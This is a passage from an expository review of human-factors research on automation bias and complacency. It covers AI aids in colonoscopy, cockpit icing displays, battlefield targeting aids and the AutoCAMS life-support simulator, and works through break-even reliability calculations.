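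After the AI arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which was also below the earlier unaided rate, though not significantly so after adjustment. This makes a general change, such as in patients or workload, more plausible, because it would lower the rates both with and without AI. The Polish data also fit the interpretation that Budzyń and colleagues favour, in which AI made doctors less vigilant and then made up only part of the loss. They point out that doctors in the control groups of randomised trials may have become less vigilant too, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI.

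The decline was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men. The men's decline was small enough to be chance. The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, but these were too rare for the study to rule out a meaningful loss.

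A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), examined what happens after doctors stop using AI. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
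|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |
| Experienced | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The low end of that interval corresponds to a fall of about 5 percentage points, so a modest loss of skill is still possible.

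Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If detection recovers once doctors stop using AI, the Polish decline was probably a temporary drop in effort or attention rather than a lasting loss of skill. But the experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to become less vigilant. Neither study followed doctors through years of regular use, when a loss of skill would be most likely.

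AI may affect trainees differently, since they are still learning what to look for. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in later colonoscopies among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six endoscopists. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors showed no lasting gain or loss after the researchers adjusted for differences among their patients.

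In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their effort to other parts of the examination, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for more rigorous trials. Practice without AI resembles the ten minutes of manual control that restored monitoring in the 1996 gauge experiment. But doctors who practise on patients could miss growths that the AI would have helped them find. Practising on simulators or recorded cases would avoid this risk.

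## Advice on action in aircraft icing and battlefield targeting

A doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis still has to choose the treatment, but some aids recommend the action itself. Cockpit designers distinguish between a status display, which shows the machine's assessment of the situation ("ice on the tail"), and a command display, which shows what to do about it ("retract the flaps"), usually without the reasons. A status display automates information analysis, while a command display also automates the decision. The person still carries out the action in both cases.

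In 1990, Crocoll and Coury compared status information with recommendations in a simulated air-defence task. Participants identified aircraft and decided whether to fire, with an aid that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the aid's judgment of whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, some saw a recommendation to fire or hold fire, and some saw both. All three versions helped about equally when the aid was right. When it was wrong, participants who saw only the status did better than those who saw a recommendation.

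This comparison avoids a problem with the visual-search cues, where a location carried far more information than firing advice of the same reliability. If the rule is to fire on every hostile aircraft and no others, "hostile" and "fire" carry the same information, so any difference must come from how people use the two messages. Someone who sees "hostile" still has to decide what to do, and may look at the aircraft again while deciding, whereas "fire" already states the action. This explanation is plausible, but only a record of what people looked at could confirm it.

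### Ice on the wing or the tail

Ice disturbs the flow of air over an aircraft, so a wing or the tailplane can stall (lose its lift) in conditions that would normally be safe. The recoveries are nearly opposite, so a pilot who mistakes one stall for the other makes it worse. After a wing stall, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. In a tailplane stall, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot has to pull it up and retract the flaps.

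*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a project to help pilots with this diagnosis. Existing sensors mostly detected the ice itself, but its thickness is a poor guide to its effect on the aircraft. The project's system would instead infer the effect from how the aircraft was flying. The full design covered all four stages of automation, because it would also switch on the de-icing equipment and keep the aircraft within the narrower limits that ice imposes.

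Pilots had few other sources of information. The project sent 6,407 questionnaires to regional airline pilots, and 93 percent of the 386 who replied said they relied mainly on looking for ice, though these pilots may not be typical. Pilots can't see the tailplane from the cockpit, and at night they may see little else. An autopilot can also hide the problem by correcting for the ice, so the pilot doesn't feel the changes in handling that would have revealed it.

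Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested automated aids for handling icing in a moving simulator. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. The displays were right 70 percent of the time. The simulator also shook the airframe or the controls as real ice would, which gave attentive pilots some raw data to check the displays against.

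| Information from the aid | Icing encounters that ended in a stall |
|---|---|
| None | 30.00 percent |
| Accurate | 18.08 percent |
| Inaccurate | 88.89 percent |

Unaided pilots avoided a stall in 70 of every 100 encounters. With a wrong display, they avoided one in only 11 of every 100, so the display led to stalls in about five-sixths of the encounters they would otherwise have flown safely. A correct display had a much smaller effect, preventing about 12 of the 30 stalls that unaided pilots would have had. The aid could cause more stalls than it could prevent because the pilots were already fairly competent without it.

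### Whether a status display is safer

These stall rates appear to combine the status and command groups. The nine pilots in one group flew at most 126 approaches with accurate information, and no whole number of stalls in 126 or fewer approaches gives a rate that rounds to 18.08 percent. The two groups together could produce that figure. If all six wrong displays came on approaches with ice, the 18 aided pilots saw 108 in total, and 96 stalls would give 88.89 percent. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, and it fails if the published figures are averages of each pilot's own percentage.

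It would also mean that the displays were right on only 10 of the 16 approaches with ice, or 62.5 percent, because the 70 percent figure would include four approaches with no ice to locate. As with the air traffic control tool that predicts conflicts, counting the cases in which nothing happened makes an aid look more reliable than it is when someone needs it.

Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did more harm in a command display than in a status display. They concluded that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But the two groups together stalled 89 percent of the time when the display was wrong, which limits how large this advantage can be. If both groups saw equally many wrong displays, the status group must have stalled at least about 78 percent of the time, even if the command group always stalled, so a wrong status display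 was still far worse than no display.

This is probably because the diagnosis nearly determines the action. A pilot who believes the ice is on the tail will pull the nose up whether or not a display adds that instruction. A status display leaves more room for judgment when several responses could suit the same situation, as is often the case in medicine.

Unfamiliar icing conditions made wrong information more harmful too. Pilots who have never experienced a condition are less able to notice that the aircraft's shaking doesn't match the display. The survey had found gaps and misconceptions in pilots' knowledge of icing, so some of them probably couldn't interpret the raw data available to them. Training on real or simulated ice might therefore help pilots catch a display's mistakes, though this experiment didn't test that.

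Bragg and colleagues, whose project included Sarter, draw a more qualified conclusion from the same experiment. They suggest that a command display may be better when a pilot must respond immediately, as in a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions. A status display may be better when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. These rules can conflict in icing, because a stall close to the ground is urgent and the wrong recovery can be fatal.

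### The break-even reliability

The stall rates allow a rough calculation of how reliable the aid would have to be before pilots were better off with it. Suppose the display is right in a share r of icing encounters. The overall stall rate with the aid is then

18.08 × r + 88.89 × (1 − r)

Setting this equal to the unaided rate of 30.00 and solving for r gives

r = (88.89 − 30.00) / (88.89 − 18.08) = 0.83

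The aid would have to be right in about 83 percent of icing encounters just to leave the number of stalls unchanged, because each wrong display adds nearly five times as many stalls as a right one prevents. At 70 percent reliability, pilots with the aid would stall in about 39 percent of encounters.

This is well above the 70 percent that Wickens and Dixon estimated from earlier experiments. The difference isn't surprising, because their figure averages over many tasks, and in most of them a wrong cue doesn't lead people to do the opposite of what is needed.

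The calculation assumes that the three stall rates would stay the same at any reliability, which is unlikely. Pilots with a better aid would probably follow it more readily, which would improve their results when it was right and worsen them when it was wrong. The unaided rate is also uncertain because it comes from only nine pilots. The table varies one stall rate at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even reliability |
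|---|---|
| Stall rates as measured | 83 percent |
| Pilots always stall when the display is wrong | 85 percent |
| Pilots stall in 10 percent of encounters when the display is right | 75 percent |
| Unaided pilots stall in 20 percent of encounters | 97 percent |
| Unaided pilots stall in 40 percent of encounters | 69 percent |

More trust in the aid can't raise the threshold much, because pilots already stalled in nearly nine out of ten encounters when the display was wrong. It could lower the threshold considerably if pilots made better use of correct displays. The bottom two rows matter more, because if the nine unaided pilots happened to be a little worse than average, an aid would have to be almost perfect to help a typical pilot. For the same reason, an airline with well-trained crews should demand a better aid than one whose crews rarely meet ice.

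It is hard to say whether a real system would reach 83 percent. The experimenters set the 70 percent themselves, and in the project's computer simulations the neural network estimated icing severity almost perfectly. That performance depended on a very accurate model of the forces on the aircraft's control surfaces, which engineers may not have in practice. Wind can also cause errors, because Bragg and colleagues found that a downdraft in a long atmospheric wave, 8 to 24 kilometres from crest to crest, can reduce an aircraft's performance in much the same way as ice. The pilot also cannot learn where the ice is from an estimate of its severity.

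### Showing how confident the aid is

An aid's average reliability is a poor guide to any particular case, because the aid may be right much more often in some conditions than in others. Given the stall rates above, a pilot who knew only that the aid was right 70 percent of the time should have ignored it every time.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots do better when they can see a decision aid's confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural-network aid for icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence updated continually.

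Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. These reversals are especially useful because a pilot who makes an early commission error can still avoid an accident by noticing that the aircraft's condition is getting worse and trying the opposite recovery. A drop in the displayed confidence may prompt the pilot to switch sooner.

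To see how much confidence information could help, suppose an aid gives advice in 100 icing encounters. In 50 it shows high confidence and is right 90 percent of the time, and in the other 50 it shows low confidence and is right half the time, so it is right 70 times in all. The table uses Sarter and Schroeder's stall rates and assumes that pilots can completely ignore a low-confidence display.

| What the pilots do | Stalls in 100 encounters |
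|---|---|
| Use every display | 39 |
| Ignore every display | 30 |
| Use only the high-confidence displays | 28 |

In this example, confidence information makes a harmful aid slightly helpful without improving its accuracy. The gain over flying unaided is small and would disappear if the high-confidence displays were right less than 83 percent of the time. As with the proposed confidence signal for physicians, the benefit depends on whether the aid shows lower confidence when it is wrong.

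McGuirl and Sarter gave both groups an aid, so their results can't show whether the pilots who saw the updates did better than unaided pilots would have. They also did not replicate the earlier finding that incorrect command displays do more harm than incorrect status displays. The icing studies are therefore fairly strong evidence that wrong advice can be much worse than none, but weak evidence that advice about action is more dangerous than a diagnosis.

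### Choosing a target and a unit to attack it

A study of battlefield decisions gives clearer evidence of a difference between the stages. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people act as commanders in a simulated battle. On each trial, they used a map to identify the most dangerous enemy target and choose a friendly unit to attack it. They also had to respond to radio messages. They worked first without help and then with an aid that was right on 60 or 80 percent of trials.

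Hora de Carvalho (2024), in *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications*, describes the four versions of the aid.

| Type of aid | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Information automation | Every possible pairing of target and unit, with the distances between targets, units and headquarters |
| Low decision automation | Every pairing, in order of priority |
| Medium decision automation | The three best pairings |
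| High decision automation | The single best pairing |

The three kinds of decision automation roughly match levels two to four on the ten-point scale. Participants made the final choice in all three, so even the highest level was well short of a machine that acts by itself.

With correct advice, participants decided significantly faster than they did without an aid, but no more accurately. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy to 70 percent, from 89 percent without an aid. At 80 percent reliability, failures reduced accuracy more with all three kinds of decision automation than with information automation. At 60 percent reliability, failures reduced accuracy with both.

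The participants apparently did some checking. When the advice was wrong, they took longer to decide than when it was right, and about as long as they had with no aid. The average time can't show whether most participants checked a little or a few checked thoroughly.

Rovira and her co-authors' preferred explanation for the difference between the aids is that a person who receives only information still has to work out the options and compare them. This keeps them looking at the distances on the map, where an error may show up. With a recommendation, they can skip the comparison and never look at the data that would reveal the mistake. Participants who had information automation did report a higher mental workload. High decision automation let people respond faster to the radio messages, because the recommendation freed up effort that might otherwise have caught the errors.

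According to Hora de Carvalho, some of the data was also not immediately available to users at the highest level of decision automation. Part of the harm at that level may therefore come from hidden raw data rather than from the recommendation itself. But the ranked list, which kept every pairing in view, also did more damage than information automation at the higher reliability.

### Why a better aid can make each failure worse

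A wrong recommendation did more harm when the aid was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent. As with the constant, highly reliable gauge monitor in Toronto, people probably checked the more reliable aid less, so they were more likely to miss each failure.

A more reliable aid can do less total harm even if each of its failures does more. Raising reliability from 60 to 80 percent halves the number of failures, so the better aid does more total harm through its failures only if each one is more than twice as harmful. In 100 trials, the better aid fails 20 times, and if each failure lowers accuracy by 19 points, those failures cause about 4 more wrong decisions. The less reliable aid fails 40 times, so it would cause just as many if each failure lowered accuracy by 9.5 points. Each unexpected failure still does more harm with the better aid, which matters a great deal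 when a single wrong decision can kill someone.

This result also undermines the icing calculation's assumption of fixed stall rates. People adjusted their behaviour to the aid's reliability, so a designer can't measure performance with a poor aid and assume people will treat its mistakes the same way after engineers improve it.

The targeting aid's break-even reliability depends on how much correct advice improves accuracy. The study found no significant improvement, but it was small and could easily have missed a slight one. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 19 points and correct advice raises it by g points, the break-even reliability is 19 / (19 + g).

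| Accuracy with right advice | Gain over no aid | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 89 percent | 0 points | 100 percent |
| 91 percent | 2 points | 90 percent |
| 94 percent | 5 points | 79 percent |
| 100 percent | 11 points | 63 percent |

If right advice brought no gain, an aid that was 80 percent reliable would lower accuracy from 89 to about 85 percent. To break even at that reliability, right advice would have to raise accuracy to almost 94 percent. If wrong advice always lowered accuracy by 19 points, an aid that was right 60 percent of the time would lower overall accuracy even if its users made no mistakes when it was right. That assumption is doubtful, because wrong advice lowered accuracy by less at the lower reliability.

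A commander might accept a small loss of accuracy in return for speed, since a target can move or fire first. The table does not account for this. Participants always worked without the aid first, so some of the gain in speed may have come from practice. Practice should also have made them more accurate, so wrong advice may have lowered accuracy by more than the 19 points measured.

Participants' stated trust again did not reflect the aid's quality. They trusted decision automation more than information automation, even though failures of decision automation did more damage at 80 percent reliability. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly between 60 and 80 percent reliability. There was also a first-failure effect, so the averages probably understate the risk to a commander whose aid has worked well for months.

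### How advice shapes the search for alternatives

Both simulations gave people little time, so haste might explain why they followed wrong advice. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied a slower decision, in which airline pilots used a computer to replan a flight around bad weather. In one version of the tool, pilots sketched a route and the computer worked out details such as fuel use. In a second, pilots set requirements and the computer found a route that met them. In a third, the computer proposed a route as soon as a problem arose, but pilots could still sketch alternatives.

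When the computer's route was poor, pilots who had received it automatically were more likely to accept it than those who had only sketched their own. Some routes were poor because the computer ignored uncertainty in the weather forecast. An experienced pilot would normally leave a wide margin around a storm that might grow or move. Pilots who began with a finished route seem to have judged the weather with that route in mind, so they had less reason to ask what the computer had left out.

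The timing of the advice seems to matter here as much as its content. Mammogram readers who searched before seeing any prompts missed fewer cancers. A flight-planning tool could similarly wait until the pilot has sketched a route before showing its own. The pilot would lose some time on every flight, including the many on which the computer's route is fine.

Two years earlier, Kathleen Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani had found a related effect in crews who used a checklist to handle a simulated emergency. Skitka later adapted this study for her written scenarios. The cues were ambiguous. One engine showed signs of fire, but the other was more badly damaged, so a crew that shut down the first would be left with the worse one. Some crews had a paper checklist, and others had an electronic one that sensed the state of the aircraft and recommended shutting down the first engine. With the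 electronic checklist, 75 percent of crews shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 percent of those with paper.

The percentages are exact quarters, so the groups may have been very small. If there were only four crews in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of paper about a quarter of the time. The electronic checklist also checked the aircraft's systems for the crew as well as recommending an action, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

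Recordings of the crews' conversations show that the more automated the checklist was, the fewer pieces of information they discussed before deciding, which may partly explain what went wrong. Skitka's students, who saw the computer's report and the gauge readings side by side, mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. The crews with the electronic checklist could also see the readings, but they had to bring them up themselves, and the checklist had already given an answer.

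## Checking automated diagnoses in a space-station simulator

When a crew follows an electronic checklist's advice and shuts down the wrong engine, the error alone doesn't prove that the crew was complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection in 2000. Even an ideal observer will miss some failures, and it can be rational to check a machine rarely if it is nearly always right. To show complacency, a researcher would have to establish how often an ideal operator would check, and then show that the real operator checked less often. That ideal is very difficult to define, according to SKYbrary, an aviation-safety website.

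### When a check is worth the time

Suppose an aid diagnoses faults and the operator can check each diagnosis. A check takes 60 seconds and exposes 80 percent of wrong diagnoses, and an error that nobody detects costs an hour. If a share p of the diagnoses are wrong, a check saves on average

0.8 × 3,600 × p = 2,880 × p seconds

The check pays for itself when this is more than 60 seconds, which happens when p is above about 2.1 percent.

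| Diagnoses that are wrong | Average time lost per diagnosis, never checking | Average time lost per diagnosis, always checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 36 seconds | 67 seconds |
| 2 percent | 72 seconds | 74 seconds |
| 4 percent | 144 seconds | 89 seconds |
| 10 percent | 360 seconds | 132 seconds |

When 2 percent of the automated diagnoses are wrong, an operator who never checks them loses slightly less time than one who always does, but misses every wrong diagnosis. At 4 percent, the operator should check every time, and will still miss one wrong diagnosis in five. A missed error alone therefore doesn't show whether the operator checked too little.

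The argument justifies skipping checks in fewer cases than it seems to. If an undetected error led to ten hours of lost time instead of one, checking would save time on average at any error rate above 0.2 percent, and in a spacecraft or an airliner the consequences can be far worse. Operators also rarely know the error rate. After 20 correct diagnoses in a row, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval). Ruling out a rate above 2.1 percent would take more than 140 correct diagnoses in a row, so a short run of correct diagnoses does not justify a decision to stop checking the aid.

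*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model for calculating the best way to divide attention between tasks in a flight simulation where one task is automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. Quite different error rates can call for the same behaviour, as in the table, where an operator should check every time at both 4 and 10 percent. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that incurred higher penalties than the others. This supports the original reading of such results as complacency, if the penalties in the model are realistic.

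### Is complacency a folk concept?

Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word "complacency". *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that using it blames the operator for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made complacency their main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that passes for a scientific one. They argued that researchers who use such models swap one label for another instead of breaking a large idea into parts they can measure. No observation can prove the model wrong, and people readily extend it to situations it wasn't meant to cover. The first criticism applies to NASA's old definition of complacency because it doesn't explain how self-satisfaction would make a pilot less vigilant.

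Sidney Dekker and David Woods had criticised other concepts in the field in 2002. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) answered both papers with a defence of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, and that all three are distinct from performance. The distinction from performance matters most, because a concept that is only another name for poor performance can't explain it. Their defence centred on those three concepts, so researchers still had to show that complacency was measurable and distinct from performance.

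Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, was not persuaded and repeated the psychologist John Flach's warning about circular reasoning. An investigator says a crew lost situation awareness because it was complacent, then uses the loss of situation awareness as evidence of complacency. According to Dekker, NTSB investigators reasoned this way about a crew who took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in an accident that killed 49 people. He also described a criminal case in which prosecutors called an operator negligent for having "lost situation awareness". A careful laboratory definition does not protect that operator, because courts and coroners treat the term as a fact about a person's mind.

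Dekker is right about the danger, but he overstates the case when he writes that Moray and Inagaki showed that complacency is nonsense. Their argument sets a condition for using the word that an experimenter can try to meet. The standard for checking and the record of what people checked must both be independent of whether they missed the failure.

### Counting the readings people open

Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of the life-support system in a remote space capsule. The system automatically controls oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. The oxygen and nitrogen equipment can develop nine kinds of fault, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor. When a fault occurs, an alarm light turns red, and the operator has to identify the fault and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during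 which the operator controls the affected equipment by hand. The light then turns green if the repair was the right one; otherwise it stays red and the operator has to try again.

An automated aid can diagnose the fault, and the operator can verify the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings. Each of these stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then it appears for ten seconds, so the computer records every reading the operator opens. The researchers also analyzed each fault to determine which readings would confirm or refute a diagnosis beyond doubt. The simplest faults require two readings, and others require three or four. For the hardest, the operator has to open two readings and make two adjustments to the system to see how it responds.

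The main measure is the share of these necessary steps that a person completes before ordering a repair. It avoids Flach's circle because the computer can score it on faults that the aid diagnosed correctly, when there was no failure to miss. It does not fully answer Moray and Inagaki, because the standard is the amount of checking needed to settle whether a diagnosis is right, and an ideal operator might decide that this wasn't worth the effort. If a full check takes 15 seconds and a wrong repair wastes 90, for example, checking saves time only when more than about 17 percent of diagnoses are wrong. The three aids compared below were wrong on only 1 fault in 19. The stricter standard is still reasonable because the experimenters told people to check every diagnosis, and a real crew short of oxygen would lose more than time.

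In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey used this measure to test a form of training. Some participants saw a few wrong diagnoses while practising with the aid, and the others were only told that it could be wrong. Both groups later checked less than they needed to, but the first group was less complacent. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis during the experiment, 21 percent of participants followed it. They had generally verified the aid's diagnoses poorly, and only a minority of the participants who had checked everything made the error. In a companion experiment by Bahner, Monika Elepfandt and Manzey, 75 percent followed a wrong diagnosis, so the rate evidently varies widely even within one simulator.

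### Three aids compared

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, then asked whether checking depends on how much the aid does. They trained 56 engineering students for most of a day and randomly assigned them to four groups of 14. One group had no aid, and the other three had aids that gave the same diagnosis but differed in what they did next.

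| Aid | What it did | What was left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | Named the fault | Choosing and carrying out the response |
| Diagnosis and advice | Also listed the necessary actions | Carrying them out |
| Full support | Also carried out the actions, once the person approved | Approving the diagnosis and plan |

The aids cover successive stages of the task, from information analysis to action implementation, so each has a higher degree of automation than the one before. The students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the middle three blocks, the aids diagnosed all 18 faults correctly, then misdiagnosed an additional fault at the end. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

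Routine performance improved with every aid. In the first block, the groups diagnosed 81 to 87 percent of faults correctly. In later blocks, the groups with an aid diagnosed nearly all faults correctly, while the group without one averaged 91 percent. Full support brought the largest gains. Students who had it reported the largest drop in workload and remembered the carbon dioxide readings better from the start, whereas those with the other aids improved more slowly.

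| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and advice | Full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from alarm to correct repair order | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
| Average time oxygen was out of range | 143 seconds | 138 seconds | 103 seconds |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

The result in the first row is surprising because all three aids gave the same help with diagnosis. Students with full support seem to have been quicker because they accepted the diagnosis sooner. They spent significantly less time verifying it than students who were given only the diagnosis.

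Over the three blocks, students saved some of this time by opening fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues reasonably regard as learning to check efficiently. They still completed about 94 percent of the necessary steps on average, and this figure didn't fall. Checking was almost complete in every group for the simplest faults. For the hardest ones, students with full support completed fewer steps than the others, and most of the steps they skipped were adjustments to the system. This fits Moray and Inagaki's argument in one respect, since people cut back where checking was most demanding. But checking was just as demanding for the other two groups, and they skipped less of it. Manzey and colleagues suggest that students with full support had got out of the habit of making adjustments, because the aid made all of them during repairs.

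Less thorough checking did not lead to more commission errors. The group with full support followed the wrong diagnosis slightly less often than the others, and Manzey and colleagues conclude that the degree of automation did not affect this risk. With 14 people in each group, the true difference could easily be 30 percentage points in either direction, so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as the one Rovira and colleagues found with targeting advice. It is also possible that the stage of automation matters less here because every aid gave the same diagnosis, and whoever accepted it went on to order the wrong repair.

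This experiment included an unaided group, which many of the medical studies lack. Only 1 of the 14 unaided people misdiagnosed the fault that the aids got wrong, compared with 18 of the 42 people with an aid, so a wrong diagnosis did far more harm than no diagnosis. Over the whole session, however, people with an aid got about 98 percent of the 19 faults right, compared with roughly 91 percent for the unaided group. If these rates held at any reliability, an aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before its users lost that advantage.

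### After the aid was switched off

In the last block, everyone diagnosed and managed the faults by hand again. The students who had spent two hours using a diagnostic aid were as accurate at diagnosis as they had been in the first block, and faster.

Students with the two lesser aids had kept controlling the equipment themselves, and they held the oxygen level in range better than in the first block. Those with full support did slightly worse than before. This was probably due to missed practice more than lost skill, since nobody had much skill to lose after a day's training. The evidence is fairly weak, because the difference was significant when Manzey and colleagues combined the two lesser aids into one group, and it appeared in only one of three measures.

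In an earlier experiment, in 2002, Bernd Lorenz and colleagues used a similar simulation to compare an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them within a fixed time. Operators with the second aid spent more time checking its diagnoses, apparently because they had to wait anyway. In 2012, by contrast, students could approve the plan as soon as they liked, and those with full support checked less. A forced delay might therefore encourage checking, although the two aids in 2002 also differed in time pressure. Manzey and colleagues first describe the 2002 experiment as showing better manual performance after the more automated aid, but later cite it in favour of medium automation, so it does little to show which level is better for skills.

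### Three ways to follow a wrong diagnosis

Skitka had argued that people who follow a wrong directive usually haven't looked at the gauges. The AutoCAMS records showed which readings each student had opened. In the 2012 study, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to show that the aid was wrong. The other 7 had skipped part of the check.

Those 11 may have noticed the contradiction and decided to believe the aid, which is how many people imagine automation bias, or they may have opened the readings without taking them in. The time they spent on each reading suggests the second explanation. While the aid was right, students who would later catch its error spent about as long on each reading as those who would later miss it. When the diagnosis was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, as if puzzled, while those who missed it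 went through the contradictory readings at their usual pace.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. People naturally stop to think when they notice a contradiction, so they may have slowed down only because they had noticed one. And someone who sees an odd reading and dismisses it at once wouldn't slow down much either. To separate these explanations, Manzey and colleagues had to ask people what they had seen.

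They did so in a second experiment with 88 students, all of whom used the aid with full support. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. The student then had to name the aid's diagnosis, the readings they had opened and the critical relations between those readings.

| What the student did before following the wrong diagnosis | Students |
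|---|---|
| Skipped some of the necessary readings | 6 |
| Opened them all but could not report correctly what they showed | 4 |
| Opened them all, reported the contradiction and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked. Those who missed the error therefore had an unusually poor grasp of what had been on the screen. Only one student clearly discounted contrary data, and he couldn't clearly explain why.

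Three of the four students who had looked at the data without taking it in said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid had been right. It was much lower. The airline pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire message also remembered confirming signs that had not been there. In the AutoCAMS study, the log shows that the students had opened the reading, so they had either misread it or misremembered it within moments. Manzey and colleagues attribute this to inattention and think it unlikely that the diagnosis biased how students interpreted the readings. But three students reported the exact value that the diagnosis implied, which suggests that they filled in the reading they had missed with the one they expected.

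An interface could make operators open every necessary reading before they approve a repair. This might have helped the 6 students who skipped some readings, but not the 4 who opened them all. If checking became a routine series of clicks, more operators might open readings without taking them in. Similarly, moving or superimposing displays did not make people take in the gauges in the earlier experiments. Asking operators to type in the nitrogen flow would take longer, but it would be a better test of whether they had read it.

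It also shows a gap in the measure of complacency, which counts the readings a student opened. By that count, 11 of the 18 students who made the error in the first experiment were not complacent at all.

### Failures and good experience

The second experiment also tested how people's experience with the aid affects checking. Manzey and colleagues expected each correct diagnosis to raise trust and make checking seem less necessary. Skipping a check would then usually have no bad consequences, which would encourage more skipping. They expected a failure of the aid to have the opposite effect, and one failure to outweigh many successes.

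The experiment had four groups of 22 students. Two groups saw 5 correct diagnoses before the wrong one at the end of the session, and the other two saw 20. In each pair, one group had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start. All the students expected five half-hour blocks, so they couldn't tell when the last fault was coming. The table shows how many followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
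|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

In the two longer sessions, trust rose as expected over the first three blocks among students who experienced no early failure. It dropped sharply after an early failure, also as expected, and took roughly 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Students who had experienced an early failure completed 97 percent of the necessary checking steps, compared with 92 percent for the others, without taking significantly longer. This difference lasted for the whole session, even as their trust returned.

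Seeing correct diagnoses had much less effect than the theory predicts. It raised trust but did not significantly reduce checking, and students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow the wrong one than those who had seen 5. Two hours may be too short for people to develop a habit of skipping checks. The officers of the Royal Majesty, by comparison, had about three years of good service from their GPS. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people check more after a failure, but it reveals little about how a long run of successes reduces checking.

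### How general is the first-failure effect?

Of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail, 9 followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. This is a first-failure effect, like the one in the targeting study. With so few errors, the difference is only just statistically significant. By an exact calculation, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 1 time in 20. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the first experiment, 5 of the 14 students with full support followed their first wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones. In the second, 3 of 22 did so after 20 correct ones, perhaps because they had an extra day of practice.

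Other experiments do not show the effect. In the 1993 study, participants whose engine monitor had constant reliability encountered at least 20 failures but caught only about a third of them. If the first failure were enough to make people vigilant, they should have caught most of the later ones.

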